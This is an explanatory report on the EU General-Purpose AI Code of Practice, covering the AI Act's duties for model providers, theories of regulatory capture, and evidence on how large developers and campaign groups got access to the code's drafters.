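# Regulatory capture and frontier AI codes: lobbying, US pressure and the EU code of practice

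## The EU code of practice and the law behind it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the "EU code") is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. The code sets out in detail how developers can comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code in a little over nine months, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

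Large developers and the US government tried to influence the code while the experts were writing it, and each developer then had to decide whether to sign. The code therefore bears on the old question of whether an industry that helps write its own rules bends them in its favour. How far the industry could do that here depended on how much the law had left open.

Five EU bodies recur in this history:

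- The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws, and it alone supervises general-purpose models.
- The AI Office is the part of the Commission that oversaw the drafting of the code and carries out that supervision.
- The AI Board consists of one representative per member state and advises on how to apply the Act.
- The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, amends and adopts laws jointly with the Council.
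- The Council of the European Union consists of ministers from the national governments.

### What the law requires of model providers

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, which it classifies by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, to uses with minimal or no risk. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because the same model can sort job applications for one customer and write poems for another. The legislators therefore gave these models their own chapter.

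Article 53 applies to every provider, meaning every company that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The text of the article, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains four main duties. A provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation on the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
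- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

Only the last of these gives the general public information about the model. A provider need not prepare either set of documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights (the numerical values the model acquires in training) along with information on the model's architecture and use. It must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exception does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

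"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities or impact.

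Article 55 adds four duties for such models. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with "an adequate level" of cybersecurity.

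These duties are binding but very general. Article 55 does not list required tests or set a level of risk at which a company would have to hold a model back. Somebody still had to decide what counts as adequate evaluation or security.

### Why the legislators left the detail to a code

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the bill was well advanced. Both legislative chambers then tried to cover the new technology, though neither proposed a code of practice. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Council would have extended the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details later. The Parliament preferred to put specific duties for what it called foundation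 models in the law itself.

Codes entered the text in the final negotiations between the institutions, which ended in an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. There is no public record of these talks, so any account of the motive is partly inference. The most likely origin is an informal paper that the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023. They opposed subjecting foundation models to "un-tested norms" and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead, with European standards possibly to follow. The December agreement looks like a compromise with that position, since it put the duties in the law and left the detail to a code.

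A code was also practical because detailed rules on a fast-moving technology date quickly, and a code is easier to revise than a regulation. The EU usually sets technical detail through harmonised standards, specifications that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request, but these take years. When the code came out in July 2025, the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. The legislators seem to have expected such a gap. A recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the law), which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117* reproduces, describes codes as "a central tool" for compliance, and Article 53 allows providers to rely on a code only until a harmonised standard appears.

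The legislators also allowed the Commission to write "common rules" itself if no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. This gave developers a reason to take part in the drafting, since the Commission's rules might have been stricter and would have bound them all.

### The three chapters

Separate groups of experts wrote the code's three chapters. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) counted 40 measures, of which three concern transparency, five copyright, and 32 safety and security. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number whose models carry systemic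 risk.

Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* covers the two documentation duties of Article 53 in three measures. The most concrete requires a signatory to draw up documentation for its model and keep it current. The chapter supplies a standard form for this, and a company that completes it properly has little need to guess what the AI Office will want to see.

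The best-known duty in the copyright chapter concerns web crawlers, the programs that collect text and images from websites for training. A signatory promises that its crawlers will read and follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states which pages crawlers may not fetch. It also promises to respect other suitable machine-readable signals that rightsholders use to reserve their rights. Marcelin and Apraxine report that rightsholders found robots.txt too crude, since its designers had never meant it for this purpose, but could not agree on a replacement. AI providers wanted more freedom in how to comply. Article 53 would have allowed a stricter or a looser rule, so the drafters' choice mattered.

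The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), puts Article 55 into practice. Each signatory commits to adopting a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces its models' systemic risks and ensures that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company should complete a full round of risk assessment and mitigation before it places a model on the market, according to the law firm Kennedys. Researchers at Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET regarded this chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

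The code leaves out one duty, which is to publish a summary of training content. Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the topics for a code, but the AI Office wrote the template itself. Every provider has to use that template, whether or not it has signed the code.

### What signing changes in law

Signing the code is voluntary. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply with Article 53 whether or not they sign, and with Article 55 too if the model carries systemic risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out when the code appeared that it creates no binding obligations of its own. Some representatives of model providers and other large technology companies still complained that certain measures went further than the Act. A company that takes this view can decline to sign, but it must then meet its duties under the Act in some other way.

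A signatory gains a recognised way to show that it complies, but a harmonised standard offers more. A company that follows such a standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume it has met the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The code carries no such presumption. If a signatory has carried out every measure in the safety chapter but the AI Office still suspects that its tests missed a serious risk, its adherence counts as evidence in its favour. The Commission can still examine the case on its merits and conclude that the company did not comply.

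The more tangible benefits of signing come from how the European Commission has said it will treat signatories. According to its *General FAQ*, it will focus enforcement on whether they keep to the code. If a company does not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will treat it as acting in good faith and work with it. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

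Companies that do not sign the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission expects them to report the measures they have taken and explain why these suffice, for instance through a gap analysis comparing their practice with the code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. The code thus serves as a reference point even for companies that reject it, and the burden of refusing is mainly paperwork and closer scrutiny.

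A provider can also opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of the code for the duties that chapter covers. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version, so signing the current version does not commit a company to later ones.

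### Adequacy and approval

An adequacy assessment of the code is different from approval by implementing act. In an adequacy assessment, officials examine whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish their conclusion. The AI Office and the AI Board did this on 1 August 2025 and found the code adequate. Approval by implementing act would have been more formal. An implementing act is a binding measure in which the Commission sets out how to apply a law, and here a committee of experts from the member states could have rejected the Commission's draft by qualified majority. Approval would have given the code "general validity within the Union", a phrase the Act did not define. On one reading, the code would have become the only accepted yardstick for all companies, including those that had refused to sign.

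The original wording left some doubt about which decision allowed signatories to rely on the code. Article 53 refers to "an approved code of practice", and only the passage on implementing acts used the word "approve". On a strict reading, they could not do so until the Commission had adopted an implementing act. The Commission took the more generous view that a finding of adequacy was enough.

In July 2026, the legislators deleted the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. They did this in the AI Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act best known for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. In the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they reasoned that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes "have limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They added that providers should be able to rely on a code once the Commission has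 assessed it as adequate. The Commission now makes that assessment itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

The amendment removed a legal uncertainty for signatories. It also meant that companies that had refused to sign no longer faced the possibility that the Commission would give the code general validity. The Commission can still write common rules as a fallback, but Article 56 allows this only if there is no adequate code, and one now exists.

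### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force. |
| 30 September 2024 | Drafting of the code starts with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants; workshops for model providers follow. |
| 2 May 2025 | The drafters miss the Act's deadline for a finished code. |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final code. |
| 1 August 2025 | The AI Office and the AI Board publish their finding that the code is adequate. |
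| 2 August 2025 | The duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply. |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force and ends approval by implementing act. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin. |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply. |

The ten-week delay left providers little time to study the final text. They had 23 days from its publication until their duties began, and the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August.

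For the following year the duties were law, but the Commission could not enforce them. It could not demand information, insist on access to a model or order a recall. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes this period as time for providers to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of older models have a year longer to comply.

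## What counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes a lasting shift in the rules that govern it, or in their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act left so much undecided that developers stood to gain a great deal by influencing the EU code. But companies lobby on almost every rule that affects them, and a rule can suit an industry for innocent reasons. Scholars have argued for more than fifty years about how to tell capture from ordinary influence.

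### Stigler's theory

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler rejected the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates primarily for its benefit. The article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never uses the phrase.

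Stigler started from the state's power to coerce. An industry can use that power to obtain a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. He thought most industries would rather control entry than receive cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms and the existing ones must then share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

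Stigler thought voters put up with this because they cannot vote on every policy separately and must leave most decisions to representatives with wide discretion. He estimated that oil import quotas cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, and believed an informed public would have rejected them in a direct vote.

He tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. If economic interests explained the limits, they should have been looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways carried goods over long distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were good. All three predictions held, and the three factors together accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks.

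The limits matched the railways' interests, but this does not establish that the railways caused them, because states with long rail hauls differ from other states in many ways. Texas and Louisiana provide better evidence. They allowed trucks that served only one railway station to carry up to 14,000 pounds, but allowed only 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and therefore competed with the trains.

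Stigler was willing to infer the purpose of regulation from its results, and later wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Fifty years after his article appeared, an assessment in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gave the line about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

### Capture through information

Later economists looked more closely at how a company might influence a regulator. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews this work, much of which uses a model with three levels: a political authority such as a legislature, the regulator that works for it, and a firm. The firm knows more about its own business than the legislature does, and the regulator may find out what the firm knows, so the firm has a reason to reward the regulator for keeping quiet. The review also covers threats against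 regulators, lobbying by supplying information, and the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs.

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can dominate a decision without corrupting anyone. US agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule. A company with a large staff can send an agency letters, technical comments, memoranda and petitions for years. Public interest groups lack the resources to keep up and gradually drop out, so the agency hears mostly from industry. Wagner called this "information capture" and blamed it on "filter failure", meaning that the law does nothing to make participants select and condense what they submit. She argued that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure, and even when companies are not trying to manipulate them.

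### The Carpenter and Moss test

The Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought that both academics and journalists diagnosed capture too easily. Their definition resembles the one at the start of this section, but they specify that the shift must be consistent or repeated and must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore provide:

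1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to refute;
2. evidence that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest;
3. evidence that the industry acted deliberately to obtain this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing a motive is not enough to meet the third requirement. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission could be useful because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The letter contains only a prediction by an interested observer, as Carpenter and Moss point out, though historians and politicians have often quoted it as proof that the railways had captured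 the commission. Proving capture would require showing what the commission then did and why.

Showing that an industry benefits from a regulation is not enough to prove capture either. Every regulation redistributes income, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. Carpenter and Moss thought the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's airline example, came closest to meeting all three requirements in the United States, but they considered the proof of the industry's causal role incomplete even in that case.

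The first requirement is difficult because people disagree about what the public interest is. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested taking it from the statutes that elected representatives have passed. For the EU code, this would mean comparing each clause with the AI Act. But if companies had already weakened the Act, a code that followed it faithfully would appear free of their influence.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a regulation's benefits, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. The difference matters because opponents of regulation often treat any sign of industry influence as a reason for repeal. In the same book's conclusion, they wrote that compelling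 evidence no longer supported the older, more extreme diagnoses.

Other scholars ask for less proof. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would presume capture when an agency consistently adopts what regulated firms propose. Wagner does not require intent, so unlike Carpenter and Moss, she would count an agency that companies had overwhelmed by accident. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but consider false accusations the more common error. Their standard is hard to meet for decisions that officials make in private, but easier for a code that went through several drafts, since anyone can compare the versions.

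### Two opposite accusations

In AI policy, "capture" can refer to either of two complaints. One is that large developers want heavy rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, which applies Stigler's idea of control of entry to software. Dickinson (2026) makes a recent version of this complaint in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that laws written for a specific technology tend to entrench established companies, and that firms like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

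The other complaint is that large developers want weak rules or none. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture", in which firms make a regulation less strict or less costly than the law intended or the public interest requires. It may affect a rule's wording or enforcement, or work through federal preemption, where federal law overrides state laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, two US banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised.

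The two strategies would leave different evidence:

| Where to look | Heavy rules to shut out rivals | Weak rules or none |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the drafters | Large developers ask for licences, expensive tests or narrower exemptions for small firms. | Large developers ask for deletions, optional wording or wider exemptions. |
| Changes in the text | Fixed costs rise without a matching gain in safety. | Duties shrink, or lose their deadlines and outside checks. |
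| Complaints | Small developers and open-source projects object most. | Civil society groups and independent researchers object most. |
| After adoption | Large developers defend the rules and fewer new firms enter. | Large developers seek delays and lighter enforcement. |

The requests are the most informative of these, because an honest safety rule can also hurt small firms. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman cites the US requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective. Large, established firms can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the market. If a few small AI developers left the market after a new rule, that alone would not show that their larger competitors had arranged the rule.

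The first complaint is also harder to justify for the EU code's safety and security chapter, because that chapter mostly doesn't apply to small developers. A costly clause in the transparency or copyright chapter could do more to keep out newcomers.

A large company might also take a middle course and ask the government to write its existing practices into law. It would then face few new costs, while its competitors would have to catch up. A clause that closely resembled what one or two leading developers already did would be the sign of this strategy.

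### What researchers have found in AI policy

The former congressional staffer's description of that middle strategy comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before work on the EU code began. They spoke to people in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

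Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned companies that wanted to be exempt, or wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that use a model rather than on its developer. One pointed to attempts to weaken the AI Act through a broad open-source exemption and a higher computing threshold for advanced models.

Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said that, as of early 2024, developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses and so had no market position to protect. The other, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

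The researchers also counted the interviews in which experts identified each channel of influence as important:

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
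| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to technical experts and prominent executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Paying for coverage or building close ties with journalists | 7 |

Some interviewees saw companies' own safety policies and voluntary commitments as agenda-setting, because later laws could be modelled on them. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

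These figures record opinions from a time when there was little AI regulation to capture. The researchers did not choose interviewees at random, and they showed them a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. Fifteen experts considered agenda-setting important, but that count does not show how often companies tried it or whether it worked. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

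The interviews also illustrate how hard it is to define the public interest. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal had nearly as much support.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are far more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms that enable capture, in five categories, and looked for examples in 100 news articles. They used 25 articles to check the list and the other 75, all from Reuters, to see which mechanisms occurred most. They found 249 instances in all. The two largest categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

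Birhane and colleagues conclude that the public and policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but they state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs". The 249 instances show what journalists reported, and one heavily covered story can add several. Many would fail the Carpenter and Moss test. For example, a company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily changed the law or how officials enforce it. The list is more useful as a guide to where to look for capture. The researchers also assert that successive drafts diluted the EU code until human rights protections became optional, a claim that can be checked by comparing the drafts.

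### Why influence alone is not enough

Regulators need information that only companies can give them, such as how a developer trained its model, which tests it ran and which safeguards failed. Officials who refused to talk to developers would probably write worse rules, including rules that companies could satisfy without making anything safer.

Companies often give policymakers useful information while promoting their own interests. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave lawmakers "genuinely helpful information", mixed with points that suited the company. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models this trade-off. In the model, an industry can spend money on activities that only shift a policymaker's preferences in its favour,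 or on activities that also produce useful information. The prospect of winning the policymaker over can lead the industry to produce more information, so making the policymaker immune to influence may lower the quality of the rules.

Lobbying counts as capture only if it shifts policy away from the public interest. It does not count if a company asks the drafters to delete a clause and they keep it, or if they accept a suggestion that makes the clause work better for everyone. A large number of lobbyists or meetings is therefore only a reason to look at the outcome.

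Reiss (2014) argues that a negative label like "capture" makes it harder to understand close relations between regulators and industry clearly enough to give good policy advice. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies that warn of capture when the warning serves their own interests. A developer that dislikes a safety rule can attack it as a plot by its larger rivals, even if those rivals had nothing to do with it.

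### Who supplies regulators with evidence

If regulators depend on outside knowledge, it matters who provides it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined this for the United States, where anyone may comment on the proposed rules and requests for information that federal agencies publish. They collected the comments on 40 such documents related to AI, removed short submissions, duplicates and mass campaigns, and used language models to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

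Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but only individuals cited less. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society organisations 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Tran and colleagues also looked at how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half did so at least once, but 38 commenters accounted for 55% of these citations. Of those 38 commenters, thirteen were civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves more than others did, but found no reliable difference.

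They found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This counts against a simple version of Wagner's theory, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical studies. The interviews by Wei and colleagues also count against it, since only one expert mentioned overloading officials with information, whereas nine mentioned withholding or selecting it. One of the nine complained that OpenAI had disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

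However, a citation count doesn't measure the volume or value of technical detail. A company can describe its own internal tests without citing anything, and that may be the information a regulator needs most. Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether the evidence affected regulators' decisions. They mention an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

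Companies can also speak to lawmakers and officials in other settings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. One expert in the study by Wei and colleagues reported that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. Critics of the EU code also objected to developers' access to its drafters, which a study of public comments could not have detected.

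### Testing a single clause

The Carpenter and Moss test can be applied to one clause of a code by asking four questions:

1. What does the law require on this point, and what is the requirement for?
2. Did the wording change so that the clause serves this purpose less well and suits the companies better?
3. Did companies deliberately press for the change before it happened?
4. Would the drafters probably have made the change anyway?

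Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In a hypothetical case, an early draft of a code gives them two days and the final version gives them ten. The longer deadline looks like a step backwards, because reporting is presumably meant to let the AI Office act while it can still limit the harm. Someone could dispute this by showing that reports written within two days are usually too unreliable to act on.

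If the deadline did get worse for the public, the next step is to establish who wanted the change. A written request for ten days from several large developers, sent before the change, would be good evidence of industry action. It would be weaker evidence if national authorities had asked for the same thing, or if the drafters had found that another EU law already set a ten-day limit. Without any record of requests, one could not attribute the weaker clause to the industry.

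Intent is the hardest part to prove, because companies rarely write that a change would harm the public and may sincerely believe that it would not. A company's internal documents could establish its intent, but outsiders seldom see them. Outsiders can at least check whether the reasons the company gave the drafters match what it said and did elsewhere.

A single clause is not enough to show that an industry captured a whole code, because Carpenter and Moss require a consistent or repeated shift. Showing such a shift means comparing many clauses, including those where the drafters refused changes the companies asked for.

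## Who had access to the drafters of the EU code

Developers tried to influence the EU code through the official drafting process. They also lobbied outside it, by meeting with the European Commission and sending papers to national governments. Campaign groups and writers' organisations lobbied too, but they had less time with the drafters and far fewer staff.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office designed the drafting process in the summer of 2024. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) provided for independent experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office appointed thirteen of these experts. They were unpaid and could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality. Their main task was to turn other people's submissions into a text. Participants could comment on the drafts, but the call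 gave them no vote.

One working group dealt with transparency and copyright. Three dealt with the most capable models: how to identify and assess systemic risks, how to reduce them, and how companies should organise their own risk management.

The drafting went through five steps:

1. The AI Office took applications until 25 August 2024 and held a consultation at the same time.
2. The participants first met online on 30 September. The chairs also held a workshop for model providers alone, before they had published any text.
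3. The first draft came out in November. The working groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November and the plenary, the meeting of all participants, on 22 November.
4. A second and a third draft followed. The plan for each round was that participants would comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks, while providers would also meet the chairs separately.
5. Participants sent their last comments at the end of March 2025. The chairs finished the text in private, and the Commission published it on 10 July.

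Providers therefore met the drafters before there was a draft to comment on. In its announcement of the first draft, reposted by the website The Internet of Things as *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission listed that workshop and the consultation as the basis for the text. This was a good time to raise objections, because a first draft largely determines which measures people argue about later.

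The entry rules also differed by group. Developers of general-purpose models qualified if they operated in the EU or could show that they planned to. Civil society and rightsholders' organisations had to represent a wider group and already be present in the EU, which excluded US campaign groups without a European office. Academics could join from anywhere, as individuals.

### What the campaign groups found

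The most detailed account of how this worked in practice is *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published on 30 April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate influence over politics. They interviewed insiders, several of them anonymously, and obtained confidential lobby papers. They did not report how many people they interviewed or how they chose them, and most of those they quoted came from civil society. Their account is most useful on procedure, where it can be compared with the AI Office's own call.

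More than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in taking part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Just over thirty companies were on the reported list of invitations to the provider workshops. Fifteen were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list also included France's Mistral AI and Finland's SiloAI. It shows whom the AI Office invited, but not who attended or what they asked for.

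The remaining 350 or so organisations could attend only the larger meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool that lets an audience vote on questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, said that the meetings had no chat function and that participants could respond to speakers only with emojis. They had been told in the call that they could comment during each meeting.

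They could still comment in writing, but the timetable made this hard for small organisations, which often relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. Some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot passed before the AI Office had shared the document to be discussed. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice.

Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. The council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry. This is not independent confirmation, since the investigators had interviewed two of the council's representatives, and the council's members had a direct stake in the copyright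 chapter.

The AI Office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, but according to the investigators' sources, it had not done so. If that is right, the other participants did not know what the companies had argued and so could not respond.

Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft, and van der Geest said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, though they also worried that their presence would make it look legitimate.

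### How the Commission and the companies answered

The Commission denied favouring anyone. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said everyone had an equal chance to contribute "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's call, which offered providers workshops with the chairs "in addition to their Plenary participation".

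Google had complained of the opposite in January 2025, telling the Commission that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". It was right about the numbers, since fewer than a tenth of the approved organisations were on the list for the provider workshops. But those companies could attend both the large meetings and the small ones, and Google was also able to raise this complaint with the Commission in a private meeting.

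Another defence, from Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, is that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office included civil society, although the AI Act did not require this, and gave providers direct access. But the Act did not require the AI Office to include providers either. Under Article 56, the AI Office "may invite" them, and civil society, academics and others "may support" the process. The AI Office chose to hold separate workshops for providers on the grounds that they were the "main addressees" of the code.

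The best argument for the workshops is that the drafters needed facts only developers had. Developers may also speak more freely when their critics are not in the room. These reasons could justify leaving trade secrets out of the minutes, but not withholding the minutes altogether or waiting until after the third draft to hold a workshop with civil society.

Some critics object to the whole arrangement. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* covers a study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who compared the code with the AI Act and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. They argue that the EU is giving large technology companies a growing role in implementing the rules meant to govern them. Their description fits the provider workshops, but any co-regulation in which the law sets the duties and a code written with industry spells out how to meet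 them gives companies such a role. Having that role does not show whether companies used it to weaken the rules.

### The last weeks

After the final round of comments in March 2025, most participants had no formal way to influence the text. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies still had a way to do so, saying the Commission had held bilateral meetings with them and given them exclusive access to the latest version.

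If true, this was a bigger advantage than the workshops, because the companies could object to exact wording that nobody else outside the process could see. Paul Nemitz had retired from the Commission that year after serving as a director and principal adviser, so he may well have had good information. Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. The allegation is plausible but unproven, because their opinion article did not name the companies that attended the meetings, give dates or cite a document.

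Nemitz and Oueslati suggested that the Commission might have done this because some people in the EU had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it, partly to appear friendly to innovation and partly to calm relations with Washington, which was pressing the Commission over the code. A company could therefore threaten not to sign in order to get the text diluted. In April, an anonymous civil society representative had similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

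The process encouraged this kind of bargaining from the start. The AI Office planned a closing plenary where providers could say whether they expected to use the code. A writers' organisation could threaten to leave, but its absence would not have embarrassed the Commission the way a refusal by Google or OpenAI would have.

### Lobbying through national governments

Google and Microsoft also sent confidential papers about the code to EU member states, which would later help assess its adequacy through the AI Board. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, sent a document on the copyright chapter to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy. Corporate Europe Observatory noticed that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording in a request about illegal discrimination, and concluded that they had coordinated their positions. The two companies may instead have copied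 the wording from a common source, such as a trade association's draft.

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies. SOMO also found that large technology companies now have a bigger lobbying presence in the EU than the finance, energy or chemicals sectors.

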